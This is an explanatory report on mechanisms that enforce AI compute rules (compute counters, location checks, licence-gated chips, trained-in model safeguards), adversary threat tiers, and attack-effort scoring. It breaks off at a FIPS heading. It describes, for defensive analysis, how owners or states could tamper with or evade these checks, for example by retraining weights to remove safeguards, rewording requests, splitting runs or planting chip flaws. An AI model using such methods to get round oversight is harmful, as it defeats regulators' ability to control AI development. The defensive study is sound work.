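# Assessing how well AI safety enforcement mechanisms resist tampering by states, companies and administrators

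## Safety enforcement mechanisms and what counts as tampering

An AI safety enforcement mechanism is a technical measure that makes an AI system or its underlying hardware follow a rule, or that reveals violations. The rule may come from a law, an export licence, a treaty or a company's own policy. Many such rules are based on computation. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips (accelerators, mostly graphics processors) running for weeks, and chips are harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none includes an independent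 technical check on these figures, so regulators rely on what developers report.

### What the mechanisms do

Safety enforcement mechanisms monitor, verify or restrict AI development. A compute counter is a monitoring mechanism. It adds up the operations that an accelerator performs, and the accelerator sends the total to a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already count operations and memory traffic, but that engineers added those counters for debugging and the user can reset them. A counter fit for enforcement would have to keep its total through a power cut and never let it decrease.

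A location check verifies a claim about where a chip is, such as an owner's claim that it is still in Singapore. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timings from several servers narrow the area further.

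Licence-gated chips restrict use through a licence, a short signed file that permits one particular chip to do a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells some processor features on similar terms.

A safeguard trained into a model also restricts use, but it limits the model's answers rather than the chip. The developer trains the model to decline requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. This safeguard exists only in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone with a copy of the weights can modify it through further training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists making models that withstand such modification as one of the field's unsolved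 problems.

These examples are at different stages of development. Developers already ship models with trained-in safeguards. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term and says on-chip counters and hardware off-switches still need research.

### Keys, secure boot, attestation and protected areas

Nearly all the hardware designs rely on the same few pieces of ordinary computer security. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. With secure boot, a chip checks its firmware, the built-in code that controls the hardware, at start-up and runs it only if it carries a valid signature. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor,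 meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator.

Much of this already exists in commercial chips, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. But in commercial use, the chip's owner is usually less of a threat. A cloud company that offers TEEs to its customers has little reason to cut open its own servers, whereas an enforcement mechanism has to hold against an owner who keeps the chip in a locked building and may have years to study it. CNAS follows security engineers in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including a company that wants to escape a regulation.

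### From software-only to hardware-gated

A software-only control depends on code or model weights that whoever holds the machine could in principle replace. Safeguards trained into a model are the clearest example. A hardware-gated control requires a physical component to approve an operation before it can run. For example, a security circuit on the accelerator can block an essential function until it has checked a licence.

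Most proposals lie somewhere between the two. A licence check in firmware, for example, is code that the manufacturer can change with a download. The owner cannot easily change it, because secure boot rejects any version without the manufacturer's signature, and the public key used to verify that signature is stored in memory the owner cannot rewrite. To remove the licence check, the owner must steal the signing key, find a flaw in the signed code or attack the chip itself. If the same check is in a driver, an ordinary program on the host computer, and no hardware enforces its presence, an administrator can replace it.

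Calling a mechanism "hardware-enabled" therefore gives little indication of its strength. O'Gara and colleagues apply the term to mechanisms that need only a firmware or driver update, as long as they use security features already in the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that aims to catch the diversion of exported AI chips, uses the even broader term "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical methods. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version would accept either on-site audits or timed location checks. Eastland reported late in 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

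CNAS proposes strengthening tamper resistance in stages, starting with firmware licences for exports to places with a high risk of diversion, followed by chips that reveal tampering, and finally hardened chips in later generations.

### Resistant, evident, responsive

A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter without authorisation. A claim of tamper resistance has a definite meaning only if it specifies how hard, and for which adversary.

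Tamper-evident devices leave traces of alteration that inspectors can find. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a casing that nobody can remove without visible damage. The casing does not prevent tampering, so it is useful only at sites that inspectors visit. CNAS thinks this level of security could be sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally.

Tamper-responsive devices react immediately to an intrusion. A sensor in the casing may trigger the erasure of the chip's keys, after which the chip can no longer sign its reports or, in some designs, start at all. More drastic versions destroy part of the chip. The drawback is the risk of false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one chip could still disrupt training in a cluster of thousands.

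Policy proposals also use the term "tamper-proof", but no laboratory test can establish that a chip meets that standard. If a certain team with certain equipment fails to break a chip in six months, others might still succeed. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as impossible to tamper with within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. This makes the claim intelligible, but whether a chip qualifies depends on the list of relevant attackers, which changes over time. They report that the electron microscopes that image a chip's circuits and the ion beams that can alter them are both getting cheaper. A chip could therefore meet the definition one year and fail it a few years later without any change to the chip. Ansari instead grades resistance by class of adversary. Against a state with its own semiconductor laboratory, Ansari's goal is for an attack to leave evidence,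 on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

### Tampering and evasion

Tampering with a mechanism means altering its code, circuits or stored values, or exposing its secret keys. Someone who evades the mechanism instead leaves all of these as the designer intended and commits the violation somewhere the mechanism does not cover.

| Mechanism | Tampering | Evasion |
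|---|---|---|
| Compute counter | Lowering the stored total | Doing the work on chips that have no counter |
| Licence-gated chip | Disabling the circuit that slows the chip | Stockpiling licences and using them all at once |
| Location check | Copying the chip's private key to a chip elsewhere | Answering over a fast private line, so that the chip seems nearer |
| Trained-in safeguard | Retraining the weights | Wording a request so that the safeguard does not trigger |

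The definition has to cover secrecy because copying a chip's key may leave the original chip looking and working exactly as before, even though its signature no longer proves anything about where the chip is.

Some evasion requires no contact with the enforcement mechanism. Accelerators made before any attestation requirement will keep working for years, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any hardware regime during that transition. An operator can also split a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, dividing the training into 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each could have hidden it from a reporting threshold set above that size. Better seals on declared chips would not help against either form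 of evasion, but chip registers might, as might cloud providers sharing information about their customers.

A mislabelled workload is harder to classify as evasion or tampering. Suppose an operator trains a new model but declares the job as inference, the running of a finished model. If the mechanism only records what the operator enters, the false label is evasion, because the mechanism itself is unchanged. Other mechanisms infer the kind of work from power draw, network traffic and similar signals. Adding pointless computation to blur these signals is also evasion, because an intact classifier would still give the wrong answer. Ansari cites 95% accuracy for such classifiers across ten model architectures in cooperative conditions, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. The operator tampers with the mechanism only by changing the classifier or falsifying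 the readings before they reach it. The regulator may see the same wrong entry in every case, but a stronger casing around the measuring device would prevent only the tampering.

Unplugging a chip is usually not an attack on its counter, because a chip without power does no computation for the counter to miss. But if the rule requires a weekly report, a missing report breaks the rule even though the mechanism is intact, and a remote regulator cannot tell whether the chip is dead or on a workbench in another country. Someone can also cut the power to attack the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a cut at the wrong moment may leave a false total in permanent memory, and that electronic safeguards may stop protecting a chip that has no power. Cutting the power to corrupt the total is tampering because it makes a stored value wrong, whereas switching a chip off to save electricity is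 not. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst whenever the measurements cannot rule out a forbidden place. Regulators could apply the same policy to silent chips, but they would routinely suspect chips that had merely failed, because accelerators in large clusters fail often.

Legal drafters may prefer a broader definition of tampering. A June 2026 draft amendment in the US House of Representatives includes any effort to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a chip security mechanism. That suits a statute meant to trigger reports of suspicious conduct, but for engineers it groups together weaknesses that need different fixes.

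### A cluster of 10,000 accelerators

In a hypothetical example, a company has declared a cluster of 10,000 accelerators to a regulator, and no single training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations. Every accelerator has an identity number in a register, a counter that signs its totals, and firmware that periodically requires a new licence. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and a run on all of it reaches the cap in about 29 days.

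Suppose the company disables the counters on ten accelerators. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations would take 79 years on those ten, but 290 days on 1,000. An attack that succeeds once in a laboratory therefore does little to weaken the cap until the company can repeat it hundreds of times. This makes the marginal attack cost, the cost of defeating one more device once the method exists, the figure to watch.

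However, a few compromised devices are sometimes enough. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such devices could connect clusters that supposedly work separately by passing averaged gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model) between them. If the regulator relied on limits to communication between chips to keep declared runs separate, ten altered accelerators might let the company declare one large run as two smaller ones, each under the cap.

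To assess the mechanisms on this cluster, one has to settle four questions:

- Against whom must they hold? The company may fear exposure or not care about it, it may have a state behind it, and the attacker may be an administrator with legitimate access.
- At what effort do they fail, in money, skill, time and access, on one accelerator and then on a thousand?
- With what chance does an inspection or a remote check detect the tampering before the forbidden run is complete?
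- How much protection is enough, given the harm that a run above the cap could do and the cost of preventing it?

How well a mechanism resists tampering depends on who is attacking it and how many chips they need to alter. A seal that takes a skilled team a week per chip to defeat would take that team 19 years to defeat on 1,000 accelerators. The same seal gives no protection against someone who holds the manufacturer's signing key, because that person could alter 10,000 accelerators with one false firmware update, without opening a case.

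## Classes of adversary and threat tiers

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Designers who claim that an enforcement mechanism resists tampering have to specify the adversary, so they sort attackers into classes, often ranked as tiers, and claim that the mechanism withstands a particular class. The claim is useful only if that class resembles the actual attackers.

### Four properties of an adversary

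Resources and skill include money, staff, equipment, time and expertise. Access is what the adversary can reach before the attack begins, such as the chip itself, an administrator's password or a job at the factory. Motive is what the adversary wants, and it largely determines how many devices they must defeat. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that stealing sensitive data may require only one compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule may require thousands or millions. Willingness to be seen is whether the adversary would go ahead even if they expected discovery.

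An adversary's resources, access and reasons to avoid detection vary independently. A night-shift data centre technician can touch every rack but has little money and no laboratory. A foreign intelligence service has money and a laboratory but must first get into the building. An AI company has money and possesses the chips, but its employees might talk and a court can seize its assets. A state that has decided to leave a treaty has no reason to hide its tampering.

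A single ladder of "sophistication" cannot rank these adversaries correctly for every mechanism. The technician is a greater threat than the intelligence service to a mechanism that relies on guards and locked doors, but the service is the greater threat to one that relies on a hardened chip. The ladder also leaves out willingness to be seen, which can matter more than skill. Seals and random inspections may deter a very capable state that wants to keep its treaty, but they do nothing against a crude smuggler who will never let an inspector in.

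### The main schemes

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out the most detailed threat tiers after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its five tiers rank attackers by operational capacity. From OC1 to OC5, the budget ceiling rises from $1,000 to $1 billion and the staff from one person to 1,000. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the same definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

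The tiers classify operations, so one attacker can appear in several of them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random. The tiers' names, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, are only illustrations, and the stated resources take precedence.

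RAND acknowledges that it has combined funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each tier includes the capacities of all those below it. This puts two very different attackers in OC3, a team of ten experienced professionals with $1 million and no access, and a lone employee with far less money and skill but significant access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore groups attackers more by the cost of defending against them than by their similarity to each other. That helps a company set a security budget, but a company that has spent its budget on keeping criminals out may still be vulnerable to its own staff.

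A bigger mismatch arises when the tiers are used for enforcement mechanisms. RAND designed them for thieves, and its outside attackers in the first three tiers start with no access to the organisation. The adversary of an enforcement mechanism often owns the chip. An engineer with a few weeks and $10,000 is at OC2 by resources, but one employed by the chip's owner can keep the accelerator on a workbench the whole time. The tiers fit better when the attacker is an outsider, such as someone trying to steal a signing key from the chip's manufacturer.

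Ansari starts from the hardware and sorts adversaries into three tiers, each with an attack surface, meaning the parts of the system that the adversary can realistically attack:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic: firmware on chips with weak secure boot, flaws in the licence check, or classifiers that a disguised workload can fool. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot address much of this.
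- Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions can also attack selected chips physically. Equipment on the open market lets them infer secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage so that a licence check fails.
- Nation-states with specialised semiconductor laboratories can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips and regards a flaw planted during design, packaging or manufacture as the more serious danger, because it spreads through a whole production run.

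Ansari's standard for the commercial and non-state tiers is that circumvention should cost more than compliance. For nation-states, Ansari wants an attack to leave evidence, which could come from an inspection, a cross-section of the chip or an inconsistency in a register.

CNAS distinguishes three settings in which governments might deploy chips: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The settings differ in how far and how openly the chip's owner will resist, regardless of budget. The same chip could be secure enough for one setting but not for another. CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department match a chip's security features to its destination when it issues export licences, and rely on the mechanisms in more adversarial settings only after testing them.

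Petrie and Aarne classify adversaries by the mechanism's purpose. Their proposed design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts the accelerator in a secure enclosure with a processor that checks rules and that outsiders can audit. They consider four scenarios. In domestic oversight, the likely adversary is a company. In treaty verification, it is a state that may hide its violations, and in treaty enforcement, it is a state that may break the treaty openly. In the fourth, the mechanism protects the owner's AI systems from thieves and rogue employees.

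| Scheme and what it sorts by | Class | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, using RAND's tiers: resources of the operation | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| | OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools |
| | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
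| | OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state support such as legal cover |
| | OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion |
| Ansari: type of actor and attack surface | Commercial | Firmware, licence logic, disguised workloads |
| | Non-state | Physical attacks on selected chips |
| | Nation-state | Laboratory work on single chips; flaws planted in the supply chain |
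| CNAS: how openly the owner resists | Minimally adversarial | Little resistance |
| | Covertly adversarial | Hidden resistance |
| | Openly adversarial | Open resistance |
| Petrie and Aarne: purpose of the mechanism | Domestic oversight | A company acting covertly through a few trusted employees |
| | Treaty verification | A state acting covertly, possibly with hundreds of staff |
| | Treaty enforcement | A state acting covertly or overtly, possibly with thousands of experts |
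| | Defence of AI systems | Outside attackers or rogue employees, who may need only one device |

No formula converts one scheme into another. A large AI company could afford the $10 million of an OC4 operation, but it has no power to intercept communications and no legal cover, so Ansari would put it in the lowest tier. Nation-states also differ in their resources. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A single OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would cost more than that.

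### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught. An overt adversary is willing to break the rule openly. The distinction comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell described covert adversaries in a paper that *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies to AI agreements. Cheating does not pay when

*p × C > G*

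where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose that a company values a forbidden training run at $200 million, and that fines and lost licences would cost it $2 billion. Any chance of detection above 10% should then deter it.

No inspection scheme, even one certain to detect cheating, can deter an adversary that gains more from cheating than it loses by being caught. On this reading, an overt adversary may be acting rationally, because its gain exceeds any penalty others can impose. The same state can therefore be covert while it values a treaty and overt once it expects the treaty to collapse or believes that a single forbidden run would give it a decisive lead.

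The type of adversary determines which kind of protection works. Petrie and Aarne match tamper evidence to covert adversaries, who care about the traces they leave. Against overt adversaries, they propose a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator. Without such a response, a promise about a chip's future use is weak, because the owner could openly remove the mechanism once the promise became inconvenient.

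*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats the members of an agreement as covert adversaries at worst, and concludes that verification need not make every secret workload physically impossible. The argument is sound for verification alone because, as Petrie and Aarne also note, there is nothing left to verify once a state openly violates a treaty. But some treaties would also need hardware limits to hold after a member leaves, and the argument does not show that they will.

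The penalty for being caught, *C*, also depends on how convincing the evidence is. Broken seals on 500 accelerators are hard to explain, but a firmware flaw that undercounts operations may look like a programmer's mistake. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to search for such flaws, or buy knowledge of them, because they offer plausible deniability. If the violator can credibly blame an accident, *C* falls even though the inspectors have found the problem.

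### The corporate adversary

Petrie and Aarne assume that AI developers under domestic regulation are covert adversaries. A developer that runs its own data centre can alter chips and cables, whereas one that rents accelerators from a cloud provider works remotely and would need the provider's help to physically access the hardware. Both can exploit firmware flaws and ambiguities in the rules.

Petrie and Aarne also expect commercial actors to attempt limited physical tampering with a strategic subset of devices, whereas Ansari describes these actors' attack surface as mostly logical. Both views can hold, depending on the company's motive. A company that wants to avoid licence fees on a whole cluster must defeat thousands of chips, and physical work on each would cost too much, but one that wants to connect two supposedly separate clusters may need to alter only a few.

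Random inspections limit how many devices a company can alter, because it must either make the alteration very hard to see or keep the altered devices away from the inspector, for example by reporting them lost. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a regulator might accept the loss of ten devices (0.1%) more readily than the loss of a thousand (10%). Hardware faults provide some cover. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, in which the run stopped 466 times in 54 days and confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. However, most such faults leave behind a broken chip that a regulator could ask to see.

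The risk of whistleblowing limits how many people a company can involve in a violation, which is why Petrie and Aarne expect a company to confine the work to a small number of trusted employees. As a rough illustration, suppose that each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The probability that nobody reports it that year is about 95% with five people (0.99⁵), 61% with 50, and below 1% with 500. Real colleagues do not decide independently, since loyalty or fear can keep a whole team silent and one resignation can lead to several others.

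The Volkswagen emissions scandal suggests that companies do not always limit a deception to a few people. Petrie and Aarne cite it as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. Dozens of employees took part in technical modifications that let vehicles pass emissions tests they should have failed, and the risk of a whistleblower did not stop them. The case cannot show how often such deceptions stay hidden, because those that are never discovered are missing from the record.

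The comparison with AI chips is also imperfect because Volkswagen designed the product it was deceiving regulators about, which made it more like a chip manufacturer than a chip buyer. A carmaker can put the same modification into every vehicle it builds, whereas an AI company that buys its accelerators has to defeat someone else's design. The closest parallel such a company could attempt is a workload that looks compliant whenever a classifier examines it.

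### The state adversary

A state can draw on people who do secret work for a living. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a covert state operation against a verification system could involve hundreds of specialists, compared with a few trusted employees at a company. In the earlier illustration, if vetting and the threat of prison cut each person's yearly chance of disclosing the secret from 1% to 0.01%, 500 people would keep it as reliably as five company employees.

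RAND warns against judging an attack by its full development cost, because a state that already maintains the tools and infrastructure pays much less for each further use. It cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A threat model based only on published cases would therefore underestimate states more than it underestimates criminals.

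Other states' intelligence services, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging still constrain a state that wants to stay covert. It has to move equipment and specialists without attracting attention, and return every chip an inspector may ask for. A state that acts openly does not face these limits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might assign thousands of experts to look for flaws, then exploit a software flaw across its whole fleet or set up a systematic process to disable the hardware.

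This somewhat weakens Ansari's view that physical attacks do not scale. At a week per chip, 1,000 accelerators would take one team 19 years but a hundred teams only ten weeks. There may not be enough equipment for that many teams, and some chips would not survive the work, so Petrie and Aarne treat the outcome as dependent on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per chip. Ansari's conclusion is more likely to hold for a state acting covertly, which would have trouble hiding a hundred laboratories, than for one acting openly.

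### The administrative adversary

An "administrative adversary" is a person or body that misuses legitimate authority over a mechanism, and so does not need to break it. Examples include the holder of the manufacturer's signing key and an operator's administrator who approves a false record. The term is not standard, and none of the four schemes has a class for such adversaries. RAND places insiders in OC3, while Petrie and Aarne treat rogue employees and the theft of authorisation keys as separate threats.

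The body that enforces the rule can also be an administrative adversary. Ansari reports concerns that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse chip registers, and that established AI firms could capture a regulator and use its controls against competitors. Neither would look like tampering, because every command would carry a valid signature. Ranking these adversaries by budget is pointless because they can use their authority without spending money.

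### Hard cases

A company may break an international rule with its government's help. The limits on corporate cheating largely depend on a government that wants to detect it, and a sympathetic government could instead prosecute whistleblowers, lend the company a semiconductor laboratory, hand over a stolen key or simply decline to inspect. Ansari's phrase "permissive jurisdictions" covers official indifference but not active help. A company with a borrowed state laboratory has both a state's equipment and an owner's access, so calling it a commercial actor understates the threat. A foreign regulator assessing such a company would do better to use the treaty-verification scenario.

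Regulators need not treat every company in a rival country as an arm of the state. Doing so would require the most expensive protection for all exported chips, including those bought by firms whose government has no interest in them. The licensing approach CNAS recommends is a reasonable compromise, because officials would set requirements by destination after considering what help a buyer there could expect. Their estimate may be wrong, and a government can change its policy long after the chips have arrived.

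An employee coerced by a foreign state is also hard to assign to a tier, because the employee looks to the company like an OC3 insider while the operation behind them may be OC4 or OC5, with specialists who choose the target, supply the tools and give the instructions. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placement of job candidates among attackers' methods. Under its rule that higher tiers include the capacities of lower ones, this case belongs in the operation's tier, but the defender can apply the rule correctly only if they know that a state is involved.

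Coercion also weakens deterrence. The employee may fear the state more than prison, so a higher chance of detection does little to change the decision. The state can deny any connection if the employee is caught, so it loses little if the attempt fails. RAND adds that companies have a significantly harder task in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. There, the agency threatening an employee may also be the one the company would report the threat to.

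A state that helped design the chip is the hardest adversary to defend against. Countries may insist on helping to design a treaty mechanism because they do not trust one another to build it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a participant could make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack, or introduce an electrical weakness that it could exploit under specific conditions. They think such flaws may be very difficult to rule out, especially in components too complex for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.

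Seals and inspections are of little use against a flaw of this kind. The manufactured chip matches the approved design, so comparing the two reveals no alteration. Exploiting the flaw may later leave traces, but that depends on what the designers chose to weaken. Petrie and Aarne propose an open design that third parties can audit. This conflicts with their aim of building the mechanism deep into the accelerator, which makes it harder to remove but also harder for outsiders to examine. They suggest using separate, open-source blocks within the chip to get some auditability and some resistance to removal.

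A state could also use the planted flaw to sabotage other countries' accelerators, either by shutting them down on a signal or by introducing small errors that slow AI development. Petrie and Aarne compare introducing such errors to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A threat model that covers only chip owners trying to escape a rule would miss the risk of sabotage, even though that risk gives those owners a good reason to refuse the mechanism.

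### When AI supplies the skill

RAND measures capability in people, time and money, so a tool that replaces skilled labour could move an attacker into a higher tier without any new staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that AI performance on cyber tasks was improving faster than the earlier trend. RAND had warned in 2024 that its assessments described the feasibility of attacks at that time and could change substantially. The definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in July 2026 still have the same staff numbers and budgets.

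Those definitions do not mention AI tools, so they can be read in two ways. If OC3 means whatever ten professionals could achieve without AI, the tier stays fixed and more people qualify for it over time, perhaps including a lone attacker with a capable model. If OC3 means ten professionals with the best tools of the day, its membership stays roughly the same but the tier becomes more dangerous each year, and protection that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be. Any claim that a mechanism withstands OC3 therefore needs to specify a date and which tools the attackers have.

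Some attacks have never depended on skill. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers in every tier, including OC1, could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and faulty configurations or deceive employees, because these attacks succeed through the defender's mistakes. AI may make such attacks more frequent, but it cannot do much to widen the group able to carry them out.

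AI is likely to weaken the other distinctions between tiers unevenly. It makes finding a flaw in firmware easier, because that is mostly intellectual work on a computer. An ion beam, a relationship with a chip factory and a government's legal protection remain as hard to obtain as before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for this reason, experts rated compromise of the hardware supply chain as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers. Ansari's boundary between commercial and non-state actors, which depends partly on physical equipment, should therefore last longer than a boundary between amateur and professional programmers.

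AI assistance could also make whistleblowers less of a restraint on companies. If a violation that once needed 50 people now needs five, the chance of keeping it secret for a year rises from 61% to 95% in the earlier illustration. The change would not show up as a larger budget, and the company would stay in the same class under all four schemes.

An adversary's willingness to be seen depends less on technology. Better tools may persuade a covert adversary that it can escape detection, but they do not reduce what it would lose if caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* already assumes that states use AI in their attacks, and its case for relying on deterrence still holds if inspectors' chance of finding a violation does not fall as attackers' tools improve.

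## Measuring the effort an attack takes

A threat tier describes the money, people and time available to an attacker. To tell whether a mechanism withstands that tier, evaluators also need to estimate how much of each the easiest successful attack would require. They can score attacks that a laboratory has tried, check a device for a list of protective features, or ask experts how feasible an attack would be.

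### Common Criteria attack potential

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. A laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores each one by attack potential, meaning the effort an attacker would need. The evaluation manual, *CEM:2022*, divides that effort into five factors.

| Factor | What it measures | Points |
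|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill in the technology and in attack methods | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this product's design | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
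| Window of opportunity | Access needed, in time and number of units | Unlimited 0; easy (under a day and under ten units) 1; moderate (under a month and under 100 units) 4; difficult (at least a month or 100 units) 10 |
| Equipment | Tools needed | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Evaluators add up the points for each attack, and the successful attack with the lowest total determines the product's rating. If that attack scores 25 or more, the product resists attackers of "High" potential. A score of 20 to 24 means it resists attackers only up to "Moderate", 14 to 19 up to "Enhanced-Basic", and 10 to 13 up to "Basic". At 9 points or fewer, the product fails at every level. A product whose developer claims High resistance therefore fails the evaluation if the laboratory finds a working attack worth 21 points.

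Common Criteria gives a scored example of an attack on a terminal with a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. If the user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker who pauses after every five guesses can make 60 an hour. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

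That time falls in the "up to a week" band, worth 1 point. A layman can carry out the attack with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so its total under Common Criteria is 1, and the mechanism fails at every level. Nobody controls access to the terminals, so access counts as "unlimited" and adds no points. An evaluator who scored it as "easy" would get a total of 2. The extra point doesn't change the rating here, but it could if the total were near a boundary.

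Common Criteria acknowledges that the point values are "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may choose values between those in the table. They must also consider how attackers might trade one factor for another, such as better equipment for less time, and score the combination that takes the least effort. The total measures effort and does not predict whether anyone will attack.

The window of opportunity for attacking an enforcement mechanism depends heavily on who the attacker is. Suppose an attack takes two months (7 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted information (3) and specialised equipment (4). A chip's owner has unlimited access, which adds no points, so the total is 20 and the chip resists only Moderate attackers. If the attacker were a thief who needed a month or more inside a guarded data centre, the difficult access would add 10 points and the chip would resist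 High attackers. Inspections can also narrow the owner's window. Common Criteria gives the example of a site where regular patrols prevent any attack that needs two undisturbed weeks.

### Developing an attack and repeating it

The general scale combines the effort of developing an attack with the effort of carrying it out. Assessing a compute cap requires separate figures for these, because a company may have to repeat the attack on hundreds of accelerators. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates them in its scale for devices in protective casings, such as payment terminals (*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, 2025). Evaluators score each factor once for "identification", which covers developing the attack and writing a script for it, and again for "exploitation", in which a different attacker follows the script on another device.

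However, evaluators then add the two scores. The table below uses ENISA's points to score two invented attacks by an owner with unlimited access.

| | Attack A, developing | Attack A, repeating | Attack B, developing | Attack B, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Up to a week: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 7 |
| Expertise | Expert: 2 | Proficient: 1 | Expert: 2 | Expert: 3 |
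| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Working chips used | Three: 8 | One: 4 | One: 4 | One: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Both attacks total 32 points, so the chip resists Moderate attackers on ENISA's scale in both cases. But the total doesn't show a regulator the difference that matters most for a cap. One proficient person, spending a week on each chip, could carry out attack A on 1,000 accelerators in 19 years, while attack B would take one expert more than 83 years.

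Scores from different scales are not comparable either. If the easiest attack on a product scores 25, the product resists High attackers on the general scale but only Moderate ones on ENISA's scale and the smart card scale. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) objects that laboratories use the smart card scale for products it was never meant for. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. Smart cards often share a secret key, so losing one key is catastrophic for a whole class of cards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) typically has its own key, so losing it breaks only one device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to recover other devices' keys.

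The smart card scale also gives points for obtaining samples and removing a chip's packaging, which are irrelevant to an attack over a network. O'Donoghue proposes grading resistance to software attacks by the attacker's expertise and time. A product at the lowest grade withstands public tools and simple automated tests, while one at the highest grade withstands specialists who spend significant time on it and write their own tools.

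### The physical requirements of FIPS 140-3

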